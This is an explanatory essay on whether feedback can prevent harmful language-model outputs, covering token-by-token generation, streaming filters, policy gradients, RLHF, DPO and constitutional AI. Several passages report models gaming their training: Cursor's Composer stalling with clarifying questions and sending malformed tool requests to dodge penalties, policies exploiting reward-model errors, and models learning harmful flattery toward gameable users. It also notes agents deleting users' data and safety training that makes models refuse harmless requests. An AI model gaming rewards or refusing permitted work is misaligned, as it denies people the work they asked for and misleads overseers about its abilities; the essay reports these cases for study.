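# Preventing harmful AI outputs or correcting them afterwards: what a language model can learn from feedback

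## Why feedback cannot change the output it judges

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are computer programs that continue a piece of text. They answer a written request, called a prompt, and many now also produce commands that other software carries out, from web searches to changes in a company's files. Some of this output is harmful, such as abuse, usable instructions for a crime, or a command that deletes data someone needed. Developers try to make harmful output rarer, and many of their methods rely on feedback, meaning any judgment of a response by a person, another model or an automatic check.

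Feedback on a response can be given only once at least a draft exists, so it can change only what the model writes afterwards. How much this matters depends on what the model can learn from feedback. Enough judgments of past answers may teach it to avoid harm before it starts writing the next one, or they may mostly teach it to stop partway through or apologize. Experiments are needed to find out which.

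Surveys of the field sort remedies by when they act. *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (2023) separates correction during training, correction while the model is generating an answer, and "post-hoc" correction, which refines an answer after generation without changing the model's weights (the numbers inside the network that training adjusts). In *Guardians and Offenders*, a review of 372 studies, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) define prevention as a tool or process that keeps harmful content from being generated at all. Prevention in this sense makes a harmful output less likely before the model has produced any part of it. A filter that blocks a finished answer may protect the reader, but it is not prevention in this sense because the model has already generated the harmful content.

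Post-hoc correction may be a counterexample to the claim that feedback comes too late, depending on who has seen the answer before it is corrected.

### One token at a time

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step the network reads the prompt and everything it has written so far, and computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Software picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the network again on the slightly longer text. *Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (2026) gives the standard formula for the probability of a whole text of $L$ tokens:

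$$P_\theta(x_1,\dots,x_L) = \prod_{t=1}^{L} P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the weights, $x_t$ the token at position $t$, and $x_{<t}$ all the tokens before it. If the three tokens of an answer have probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, each given the tokens before it, the whole answer has a probability of $0.9 \times 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.36$. If the model had drawn a different second token, it would have drawn the third from a different set of probabilities.

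Each token a language model writes depends on the earlier ones, so nothing it writes at position 50 can change position 10. *Can You Detect the Difference?* (2025) states that models of this type cannot revise a token after sampling it, and that mistakes carry forward and may pile up over a long text. The model can write "that was wrong" at position 50, but this adds tokens without removing the mistake. Software outside the network can delete tokens and restart from an earlier point, which is one of the ideas behind recovery during an answer, but the network does not do this when it generates text in the ordinary way.

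Diffusion language models are an exception. They begin with a sequence of blanks, fill in all of them in parallel, and can then blank out the low-confidence guesses and try again, so a word near the beginning may change because of a word near the end. *Diffusion Language Models* (2026) still describes token-by-token generation as the dominant approach. Diffusion models can also revise text only until it leaves the system, which is roughly what an ordinary model can do with a hidden draft.

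### Generated, shown, carried out

Three events are easy to confuse: the model generates a token, the system shows text to someone, and the system carries out an action. They may be milliseconds or minutes apart, and other software can run between them. Strictly, an output is something that leaves the system and can affect someone, such as shown text or a completed action. Text that the system still holds back is a draft.

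Whether a content filter keeps harmful text from the user can depend on when the text is shown, even if the model, filter and text are the same. *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes two ways to filter an answer that reaches the user in chunks. In synchronous mode, the system holds each chunk until the filter has scanned it, which adds some delay. In asynchronous mode, the system sends chunks immediately while the filter runs in the background. If the filter finds something inappropriate, it blocks later chunks, but the user may already have read the offending one. AWS also does not offer masking of sensitive information in asynchronous mode, presumably because the information may already be on the screen. Synchronous mode can also act too late, because a harm that becomes clear only in the fourth chunk is caught after the first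 three have been sent.

Many current models also write a good deal of text that users never see. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, tells developers that its reasoning models produce anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of hidden "reasoning tokens" on a problem. For two older models, o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* adds that users saw this reasoning only as a summary, for safety. A model can use this hidden text to change course before it answers. It can write a dangerous plan, then an objection to the plan, then a harmless answer, and only the answer leaves the system. The output is then harmless, but the model hasn't revised the dangerous plan, which stays in the text it reads and influences each later token. Some of these models also alternate between hidden reasoning and visible text, and reasoning that follows a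 visible sentence comes too late to change that sentence.

When a model uses a tool, there is a gap between requesting an action and carrying it out. According to *How tool use works*, a developer guide from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, the model writes a structured request, separate software performs the operation, and the result returns to the conversation as new text. Before deleting a folder, for example, the software can check the request, refuse it or ask a person. For some tools, including web search and code execution, Anthropic runs the operation on its own servers, usually before the developer's application receives anything, so the action has already happened by the time a person reads the answer.

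Once text has reached a reader or a command has run, even a perfect judge with unlimited computing power cannot change that output. The response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is a random draw from $\pi_{\theta_0}(y \mid x)$, where $\theta_0$ is the model's weights at the time and $\pi$ is the policy, the rule that gives each possible response to a prompt a probability. The score $r(x, y)$ depends on $y$, so nobody can compute it until $y$ exists. Training then uses the score to produce new weights $\theta_1$, which affect only later draws. A retraction or a restored backup may do a lot of good, but it is a further output and leaves $y$ unchanged.

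Post-hoc correction of a draft changes what the user receives, but once the user has read a text, a correction only adds a second text alongside it.

### How late feedback reaches later outputs

A judgment that comes too late for one output can still influence others, and it has four ways of getting there.

Feedback can change the model's weights through training. This has the widest reach, because every later conversation with that version of the model uses the new weights, and the effect lasts until someone trains the model further or replaces it. It is also slow. Most providers release a new model only every few months, according to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. Their own system, which suggests code as programmers type in the editor Cursor, has a much faster cycle. They release a new version to users and collect the data for the next step in 1.5 to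 2 hours. But the system handles over 400 million requests a day, so at an even rate the old weights still handle at least 25 million requests during each cycle. For Composer, Cursor's model for larger coding tasks, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report a cycle of about five hours in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. They expect feedback to arrive less often as models work for longer stretches without a person watching.

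Not everyone can train a model on feedback. *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* lists three obstacles: outsiders cannot retrain the largest closed models, feedback may not be available at training time, and training needs feedback in a form that can be optimised, such as a number. A business that rents a model may be limited to other methods of correction.

Feedback can also stay in the conversation as text. If a user objects that the last answer was dangerous, the objection becomes part of the model's input and immediately shifts the probabilities of all later tokens. An error message after a failed command works the same way. The weights do not change, so the effect ends with the conversation, or sooner if the text outgrows the context window (the amount a model can read at one time) and the software drops the older part. Hidden reasoning may be dropped even sooner. In models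 older than GPT-5.6, OpenAI's default was to leave out the reasoning from earlier turns when the model wrote its next reply. GPT-5.6 models keep it by default, though it does not carry over to a model from another family. A model could work out in its hidden reasoning why an answer was a mistake, but if that reasoning is left out, the next turn will include the answer without the explanation.

Stored memory can make the effect of feedback last longer. With Anthropic's memory tool, the model writes a note, the developer's application stores it, and the application can show it to the model in a later conversation. A note such as "this user's test folder holds real data" may last for years, until someone deletes it or the model overwrites it. It has an effect only where the software loads it, and other users' conversations are unaffected.

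Finally, people can change the software around the model. They can add a filter, remove a permission, or require a person to approve deletions. The change lasts until somebody undoes it and covers everyone who uses that product, but not another product that runs the same model. Jackson and colleagues give a modest example from GitHub Copilot, a rival coding assistant. In 2022 the programmer Parth Thakkar found that Copilot ran a small statistical model over eleven features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. When the score fell below 15 per cent, the software showed no suggestion. A filter like this does not change the model's tendencies. The Cursor team wanted the model itself to stop producing bad suggestions, so they had to change its weights.

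Memory notes and conversation text can also prevent harm if the model receives them before its next answer, but it must be given them each time. To avoid harm in a new conversation with no reminder or filter, the model must have the lesson in its weights.

### One update by hand

The basic rule for turning a judgment into a change of weights is the policy gradient. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models this way, writes it in roughly this shape:

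$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \Psi \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The first factor, $\Psi$, is a number that measures how good response $y$ was. The second is the direction in which to move the weights to make $y$ more likely in future. The weights move in that direction if $\Psi$ is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative.

In a small example, a model can give one of two answers to a single prompt, one harmful and one safe. It initially gives the harmful answer with probability $p = 0.30$. The harmful answer scores −1, the safe answer scores 0, and the step size is 1. The model's only adjustable weight is the log-odds of the harmful answer, $\theta = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which can take any real value while $p$ stays between 0 and 1. Its starting value is $\theta = \ln(0.30/0.70) \approx -0.847$.

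Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, the paper that gave this family of rules the name REINFORCE, derived the update for exactly such a two-way choice. With $y = 1$ for the harmful answer and $y = 0$ for the safe one, it reads

$$\Delta\theta = \text{step size} \times \text{score} \times (y - p)$$

The bracket comes from calculus: the derivative of $\ln p$ with respect to $\theta$ is $1 - p$, and that of $\ln(1-p)$ is $-p$.

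Suppose the model now draws the harmful answer. The update is $1 \times (-1) \times (1 - 0.30) = -0.70$, so the log-odds fall to about −1.547, which gives $p = 1/(1 + e^{1.547}) \approx 0.175$. A second punished sample would lower the log-odds by a further 0.825 and bring $p$ to about 0.085, and a third would bring $p$ to about 0.036.

Feedback does not change the first harmful answer. That answer came from the policy with $p = 0.30$, and every later value of $p$ applies only to later answers.

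When the model draws the safe answer, the score is 0 and the weight doesn't change. The model therefore learns only from harmful draws, which become rarer as learning succeeds. About one sample in three is harmful at the start, one in six after one update, and one in twelve after two. Under this rule, the model would learn almost nothing about a harm that appears once in a million answers, unless developers searched for prompts that produce it.

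Williams's general rule has a partial remedy, which is to subtract a baseline, such as the average score so far, from the score. With a baseline of −0.30, the safe answer counts as 0.30 better than expected, and drawing it lowers the log-odds by 0.09. Drawing the harmful answer lowers them by 0.49. On average they fall by 0.21, the same as without the baseline ($0.30 \times 0.70$). Every sample now changes the model, but the model learns no faster on average. Lambert explains that, in general, such a baseline makes the updates less noisy without changing their average direction.

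Real training differs from this sketch in ways that affect prevention. It uses steps much smaller than 1. Proximal Policy Optimization, a widely used refinement, also stops pushing an answer's probability within a batch once it has moved past a set margin. With a margin of 20 per cent, the push in the example would stop once the probability fell below 0.24.

A real answer also has many tokens, and its log-probability is the sum of theirs. Simpler methods give every token in a punished answer the same score, so the harmless words become less likely along with the harmful ones. Prompts also share weights. In Williams's full version of the rule, a weight changes only if its input was active, and the change affects any other prompt that activates the same input. Prevention depends on this sharing, since no developer can punish every harmful answer to every possible prompt. But it can also make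 a model more likely to refuse a harmless request that resembles a harmful one.

*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes the rule's gradient as that of ordinary training on example text, with each response weighted by its reward. A positive reward therefore trains the model to imitate the response, and a negative one trains it to imitate the response less, without specifying what to write instead. In the two-answer example, all the lost probability goes to the safe answer, but in a real model it can go to any other response.

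Cursor scored its Composer model partly on the edits it made to users' code. Jackson and colleagues found that the model had learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because code it never wrote could not lower its score. The rate of editing would have dropped steeply if they had not noticed and changed the scoring. They had also been discarding training examples in which the model's request to a tool was malformed, and the model learned to send malformed requests on tasks where it was likely to fail. Neither behaviour involved harms such as abuse or weapons, but a model trained to avoid harm can avoid penalties in the same way, by declining or stalling on anything that looks risky.

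Still, the method can use judgments of earlier outputs to improve later ones. For the code suggestions, Jackson and colleagues illustrate their scoring with 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects and 0 for showing nothing. With acceptance probability $a$, the expected score of showing a suggestion is $0.75a - 0.25(1-a)$, which is positive only when $a$ exceeds 0.25, so the best policy shows nothing below that point. With a more elaborate version of this scoring, they trained a model that made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. Learning was easier in this setting because each suggestion got an immediate verdict and there were hundreds of millions of requests a day, whereas harmful answers are rarer and the people they hurt may never report them.

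Cursor also learned from real outputs, but an unwanted code suggestion does little harm. When the potential harm is serious, developers can let the model produce bad answers in training, where a reward model (a second model that scores responses) evaluates them and no user sees them. The feedback comes too late to change those answers, but that hardly matters. It can still improve what the model writes after release, provided that what the model learned in training carries over.

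### Where the positions part

On one view, what a model learns from feedback carries over to later outputs, and training can make harmful ones rare before the model has written or done anything. On a second view, this is partly right, but some harmful openings will get through whatever the training, so models must also learn to recover partway through an answer by stopping, discarding or replacing it. On a third view, admission or remorse after the output is useful in a different way, even in cases where agents (models that carry out actions as well as write) have apologised after deleting people's data.

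A developer could pursue all of these remedies at once, but the views differ on how much each remedy can be relied on. That depends on the answers to four questions.

- Does a model register harm before it writes? If something in the network already marks a request as harmful while the model reads it, training has something to attach prevention to. If the harm shows only in the written words, recovery has to do more of the work.
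- How far into an answer does safety training reach? Training that changes mainly the first few tokens leaves a model with little protection once a harmful answer is under way.
- Does the training hold in new situations? Prevention needs lessons from punished drafts to transfer to prompts that nobody tried, and where they do not, what happens after a failure matters more.
- What changes when the output is an action? A user can disregard an answer after a correction, but a correction does not bring back a deleted file, and an agent may have taken several further steps before anyone looks.

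## The case for prevention by reward modelling

People can judge only tens of thousands of the answers that a language model writes in training, but a second model can learn from those judgments to score the rest. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is the best reason to think that judgments of past answers can produce a lasting tendency to avoid harm. Under ideal conditions, a short formula gives the amount of harm that remains.

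### From comparisons to scores

Reward models learn from preference data, which records which of two outputs someone judged better. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used such data to train simulated robots and programs that play Atari games. A person watched two clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. The researchers asked for comparisons because people gave these more consistently than numerical scores. People judged less than 1 per cent of what the system did, and a reward model learned to score the rest. After 900 comparisons, which took under an hour, a simulated robot could do backflips, although nobody had written a formula for scoring one.

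Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI applied reward modelling to GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), producing InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They began with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, here written by contractors. About 40 contractors then ranked sets of four to nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, so the roughly 33,000 prompts used for the reward model gave it several times as many comparisons.

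The reward model gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a number, $r(x,y)$. To fit these numbers to people's choices, developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952. It gives the probability that a person prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of winning. A lead of 1 point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73 per cent, and a lead of 3 points raises it to 95 per cent. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

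Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible under the formula. The loss for each pair is minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the chosen answer. This loss is about 0.05 if the reward model scores the chosen answer 3 points above the other, and about 3.05 if it scores it 3 points below. Training therefore corrects the reward model most when it strongly favours the rejected answer.

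The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding 100 to every score for a prompt would not change any of the predictions, so no score marks the point at which an answer becomes acceptable. If people compare two dangerous answers, the reward model still learns to score the one they prefer higher. To teach a model to avoid harm, the data must include safe answers that people preferred to harmful ones.

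InstructGPT was only modestly successful at preventing harmful outputs. When the prompt asked for respectful language, it produced about 25 per cent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but it did not do significantly better on two tests of bias. Ouyang and colleagues had put helpfulness first during training, even when a user asked for something potentially harmful. They had also stopped asking contractors whether an answer was potentially harmful, because contractors had to speculate too much about how people would use the answer. The experiment therefore shows that preferences can change a model's general behaviour, but it provides less evidence about how far training aimed at reducing harm could go.

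### How much harm the best policy keeps

Once there is a reward model, developers train the language model, or policy, to earn high scores. They use the policy-gradient rule, with a penalty for drifting away from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model after supervised fine-tuning. The goal is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

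The first term is the average score of the policy's answers. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. It is the average of $\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the new policy's answers. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. Developers want the penalty because the reward model has learned from answers close to those of the starting model and may be unreliable on very different ones. The penalty also keeps the policy from giving the same high-scoring answer every time.

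Suppose a prompt has one harmful answer and one safe answer. The starting model gives the harmful one 20 per cent of the time, and the reward model scores it 3 points lower. If the new policy gives the harmful answer with probability $p$, and the safe answer scores 0, the quantity to maximise is

$$-3p - \beta\left[p\ln\frac{p}{0.2} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{0.8}\right]$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $p$ to zero gives

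$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \ln\frac{0.2}{0.8} - \frac{3}{\beta}$$

The log-odds of the harmful answer fall by the reward gap divided by $\beta$. With $\beta = 1$, the odds drop from 0.25 to $0.25 \times e^{-3} \approx 0.0124$, a probability of about 1.2 per cent. With $\beta = 0.5$, they drop to $0.25 \times e^{-6} \approx 0.0006$, or about 0.06 per cent.

The same result holds for any number of answers, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, made it the basis of a simpler training method. The best policy is

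$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each answer keeps its starting probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score.

This helps prevention because a moderate preference turns into a strong tendency. At $\beta = 0.5$, a gap of 3 points makes the harmful answer over 300 times rarer. But the exponential factor is never zero, so any answer that the starting model could give remains possible. A million requests like the one in the example would still produce about 620 harmful answers.

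Lowering $\beta$ would shrink the remainder further but also magnify the reward model's mistakes. Suppose the starting model gives a particular bad answer once in a thousand times, and the reward model wrongly scores it 5 points above all the others, which have equal scores. The best policy gives this answer 13 per cent of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 96 per cent of the time at $\beta = 0.5$.

### Training on the pairs directly

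Rafailov and colleagues noticed that developers can also use the formula for the best policy in reverse. Solving it for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

Computing $Z(x)$ would mean adding up a term for every possible answer, which is hopeless for a real language model. But the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the term with $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss that contains no separate reward model:

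$$-\ln \sigma\big(\beta\,[\ln\rho(y_w) - \ln\rho(y_l)]\big)$$

Here $y_w$ is the answer people chose, $y_l$ is the one they rejected, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The ratio $\rho(y)$ is the policy's current probability of an answer divided by the starting model's. This method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the policy on stored pairs without drawing new samples. Each step pushes the probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected one down, most strongly for pairs that the policy currently orders wrongly. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as standard RLHF at summarising and at single-turn dialogue.

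A penalty alone only discourages a bad answer, while each pair in DPO also includes a preferred one. Training on these pairs does not guarantee that the model will give the preferred answer. The loss depends on the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities, so it can fall even as both answers become less likely. The lost probability then goes to answers that nobody compared.

### What developers do now

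The leading recipes have changed a lot since InstructGPT. In the mid-2026 Interconnects podcast *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, Lambert and Timbers, who had trained open models together, trace the changes. In 2023, Meta's Llama 2 used separate reward models for helpfulness and safety over several rounds of training. With DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025, the emphasis moved to large-scale reinforcement learning on tasks where software can check the answer, such as mathematics. Some 2026 recipes, including those for DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra, train more than ten specialist models and then teach a single general model to match them.

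Lambert thinks developers still have reward models but no longer treat them as the key target of reinforcement learning. According to Timbers, nearly all the leading recipes have dropped DPO and include preferences in the reward instead.

Harmlessness has no reference answer to check against, so a person or a model has to judge it. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes three current sources of reward: human feedback, automatic checks, and rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a language model scores one by one. Rubrics allow training on open-ended tasks, but the results depend heavily on the quality of the judging model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* (2026), released with the model of that name, reports that crowd workers still help improve the company's models by choosing preferred responses and evaluating safety.

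The formula for the best policy applies to any source of reward, including scores from AI-written judgments, as long as developers keep the drift penalty and training gets close to the optimum.

### Why rare harms are hard to train away

Training may stop well short of the optimum. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the policy-gradient rule, whose signal fades as bad answers become rarer because it directly lowers the probability of a bad answer only when the model samples one.

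If one answer in 10,000 is harmful, about 99.4 per cent of 64-answer batches contain no harmful answer ($0.9999^{64} \approx 0.994$) and so carry no direct signal about the harm. A harmful answer appears about once in 156 batches. When one answer in 100 was harmful, only 53 per cent of batches contained none.

Learning slows sharply as harmful answers become rare. With one harmful and one safe answer and no drift penalty, each sample lowers the log-odds of harm by an average amount proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the harmful answer. For small $p$, $1/p$ therefore grows at a roughly constant rate. Going from one harmful answer in 10,000 to one in 20,000 takes about ten times as many samples as going from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000.

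Training can still make a harmful answer less likely even if the model never produces it during training. Its probability falls if other answers become more likely overall, since the probabilities must sum to 1, and what the model learns from similar answers may carry over. Zhao and colleagues do not think developers should rely on this, because a failure that occurs once in a million answers still matters for a system that handles billions of requests. DPO does not clearly solve this problem, since it may not teach a model to avoid harms that are missing from the stored preference pairs.

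Their own method, RePULSe, trains a second language model to look for bad answers. The search model aims at the distribution

$$q(y \mid x) \propto \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, e^{-c\, r(x,y)}$$

where $c$ is a positive constant. This resembles the formula for the best policy with the sign of the reward reversed. It favours answers that score badly but that the current policy might still give. If one answer in 10,000 is harmful and scores 3 points lower than the rest, then with $c = 3$ harmful answers make up about 45 per cent of this distribution. Training lowers the policy's probability of the answers that the search turns up, while ordinary reinforcement learning on the policy's own samples keeps the average score high. The search model continues to learn as the policy changes.

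Zhao and colleagues first tried RePULSe on a toy problem small enough to calculate the total probability of bad outputs exactly. A small model completed the prompt "This man is a" with at most two tokens, and an output was bad if it contained a word from a list of mostly swear words. Standard methods quickly reduced this probability and then made little further progress. RePULSe kept reducing it to a much lower level, with almost the same average reward.

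They also trained models of 135 million and 1 billion parameters on 20,000 prompts, some written to provoke bad answers. On new prompts, RePULSe gave a better trade-off between average performance and the rate of very low-scoring answers. It did so with half as many updates to the policy, because half of its samples went to the search.

These are small models, and their answers were at most 100 tokens long. The advantage also depended on the policy having nearly finished its ordinary training. With a weaker drift penalty, which leaves more to learn, standard methods did far better with twice as many passes through the data. Zhao and colleagues expect the search to be harder when the starting model rarely misbehaves, as is the case for most developers with a well-trained model. In the larger experiments, they also counted an answer as bad when the reward model scored it below a threshold,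 so both the search and the results would miss any harm the reward model doesn't detect.

### When rarity protects the model

Rarity can also protect a model, because reinforcement learning can strengthen only the behaviour that the model samples. If safety training has made a harmful answer very unlikely, the model may never produce it during later training on a flawed reward. That would help its tendency to avoid harm survive further training.

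Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, tested this on 11 chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They rewarded the models for satisfying simulated users. Half the users were "gameable", meaning a harmful answer could please them. One, an aspiring fashion model, wanted to hear that smoking was a sensible way to stay thin. The researchers measured how much more harmful a model's answers to gameable users became than its answers to other users.

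In Therapy Talk, where the chatbot acts as a life coach for people with problems such as substance abuse, larger models learned much less harmful behaviour (the rank correlation between size and harm was −0.84). Size alone did not explain this, because two base models with about 7 billion parameters, which lacked the chat models' further training, became about as harmful as the smallest chat models, while chat models of the same size showed little or no harm. Eshuijs and colleagues credit safety training, which is plausible, but the base models also lacked the rest of the chat training.

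The effect of size reversed in the other two environments. In Action Advice, a general-purpose chatbot advises people who are considering something harmful for the first time, and the correlation was +0.81. In Political QA, where agreeing with a user's politics can earn a high reward, it was +0.72. To find out why, the researchers made Action Advice more like Therapy Talk one step at a time. Casting the chatbot as a therapist alone removed the positive correlation, but the result came close to Therapy Talk's only after they also told the chatbot which users were vulnerable and removed differences in writing style between the two groups. Larger models seem to respond better to an explicit reason for caution, but they are also better at picking up hints that a user wants approval.

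The protection can also fail with little warning. One model with 4 billion parameters showed no increase in harmful behaviour during the first half of training in Therapy Talk. Its harm score then rose sharply and passed those of the two smallest models in its family. Answers sampled before training poorly predicted which of the 11 models would become harmful. Each run used only 600 training prompts, so longer training might also produce harmful behaviour in some of the models that had not shown it.

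Eshuijs and colleagues suggest that the protection depends on a model learning from its own samples, and that other kinds of training may bypass it. By that reasoning, DPO on pairs written by a different model would not give the same protection, because the pairs might include a harmful answer even if the policy would rarely have given it.

### When the reward model is wrong

Prevention by reward modelling assumes that the reward model gives harmful answers lower scores, but reward models make many mistakes. InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of the contractors who supplied their training data 72.4 per cent of the time, and those of other contractors 69.6 per cent. One reason is that the contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another only about 73 per cent of the time, so even a perfect reward model could not match all of them.

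Scattered errors may not matter much. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answered at random 10 per cent of the time, and *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* argues that training is robust to erroneous rewards. Consistent errors are a bigger problem because training pushes the policy towards whatever behaviour is wrongly rewarded. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training on the video game Pong, the reward model captured only part of the goal. The policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score any, which led to extremely long rallies.

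Their answer was to keep collecting comparisons as the policy changed. Many developers have since retrained their reward models on new answers for the same reason. But Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that retraining can make matters worse, through a process they call alignment collapse. If the policy finds a kind of poor answer that the reward model overrates, it produces many such answers. These become the reward model's next training data, and the feedback on them can strengthen the errors that the policy was exploiting.

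Gauthier and colleagues trace the problem to a missing term. Standard training treats the reward model as fixed while it updates the policy. If it took later retraining into account, the policy would maximise a different reward:

$$\tilde{r}(x,y) = r(x,y) + \langle \bar{g},\, I(x,y)\rangle$$

Here $I(x,y)$ is the change in the reward model's weights caused by giving an answer slightly more influence in retraining, and $\bar{g}$ is the direction in which changing those weights raises scores on average. The product of the two, written in angle brackets, is the answer's effect on future scores. Gauthier and colleagues show that standard RLHF leaves this term out, and propose restoring it with a method they call foresighted policy optimisation.

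Computing the exact term for a large model takes too much computation, so the method uses approximations. The simplest compares an answer's score before and after the latest retraining. If the score fell, the reward model had probably overrated the answer, and the method lowers its score further. A more accurate version measures the overrating directly, but it requires people's true preferences for the answers it is correcting.

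The tests of the versions for paired comparisons used a policy with 1 billion parameters and another small language model in place of human judges. The policy wrote eight answers to each prompt and learned to imitate the one with the highest corrected score. On 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, the version with access to the judging model's preferences beat standard RLHF in 63 per cent of the comparisons that had a winner. The version without that access won 55 per cent of the comparisons that had a winner, but nearly half of its comparisons were ties. The second result is more relevant to ordinary training, which has no perfect source of preferences. It is a small gain, and TruthfulQA does not measure most kinds of harm.

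In the smaller simulations, collapse was especially likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what people wanted. Giving the reward model more capacity could substantially improve standard RLHF without any correction, so some developers may gain more from a better reward model than from a more foresighted policy.

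## The case for prevention by constitutional critique and safety fine-tuning

A low score makes an answer less likely, but it doesn't show the model what to write instead. Developers can do this by pairing prompts that tend to draw harmful answers with safe responses, and training the model to imitate those responses. People can write the responses, or a model can produce them by correcting its own drafts. Training on these corrections can teach a later model to respond safely on its first attempt.

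### Imitating a safe answer

This training is supervised fine-tuning, and its loss is the one that language models already minimise when they learn from ordinary text. For a prompt $x$ and a safe response $y$ with $T$ tokens, it is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A token the model gives a probability of 0.02 adds 3.9 to the loss, while one it gives 0.90 adds only 0.1. Training therefore changes the model most where the safe response differs from what it would otherwise have written. As the safe response becomes more likely, less probability remains for harmful ones.

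Fine-tuning on safe answers helps most when the model nearly always gives harmful ones. Take again a model with one harmful and one safe answer, a probability $p$ of harm and a step size of 1. One step of fine-tuning on the safe answer lowers the log-odds of the harmful one by $p$, while the policy gradient lowers them by only $p(1-p)$ per sample on average. At $p = 0.99$, these reductions are 0.99 and about 0.01. Reinforcement learning is slow here because the model rarely samples the safe answer, whereas fine-tuning supplies it. The advantage disappears once harm is rare, since at $p = 0.01$ both methods lower the log-odds by about 0.01 per step.

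### From second draft to first answer

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to train a harmless assistant at Anthropic without having people label harmful answers. Instead, they wrote a constitution, a set of principles for criticising, revising and judging a model's responses. They used 16 principles for the revisions, many of them similar, and described their choice as ad hoc. They started from a model trained with human feedback to be helpful but not to avoid harm, so its drafts were often harmful.

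In a mild hypothetical case, a user wants a cruel message for a brother who keeps taking their bicycle, and the model drafts one. The model then receives a fixed instruction, based on one of the principles, to identify what is harmful or unethical in the draft, and it writes a critique. Finally, it receives a second instruction to rewrite the draft without the harmful content.

| Stage | Text | Does it enter the training set? |
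|---|---|---|
| Prompt | My brother keeps taking my bike. Write him a message that will make him feel terrible. | Yes, as the prompt |
| Draft | You're a selfish leech, and the whole family thinks so. | No |
| Critique | The message insults the brother and invents an opinion for the family. | No |
| Revision | I was late for work because my bike was gone again. Please ask before you take it. | Yes, as the answer |

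The training example consists of the prompt followed directly by the revision, with no sign that a crueller message came first. Bai and colleagues trained a different model on these examples, one that had been pretrained on general text and had written none of the drafts. The new model learns to write as its first answer what the old model wrote after criticism.

The procedure can be repeated on its own output, because a prompt with its revision has the same form as a prompt with its draft. Bai and colleagues ran it four times per prompt, drawing a principle at random each time, and trained on the revisions from every round. Their 182,831 prompts, most of them written by a model, produced about 731,000 revisions. To keep the new model useful, they also trained it on two of the helpful model's answers to each of 135,296 ordinary requests.

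The first revision almost always removed most of the harm, and later ones made smaller changes. Many of the critiques were inaccurate or overstated. In a published example about shoplifting, the fourth critique was that talk of illegality might be too intense for young children, though the request had not mentioned children. Large models did about as well when they revised without writing a critique first. Only the revision enters the training set, so a bad critique does no lasting damage if the revision is good.

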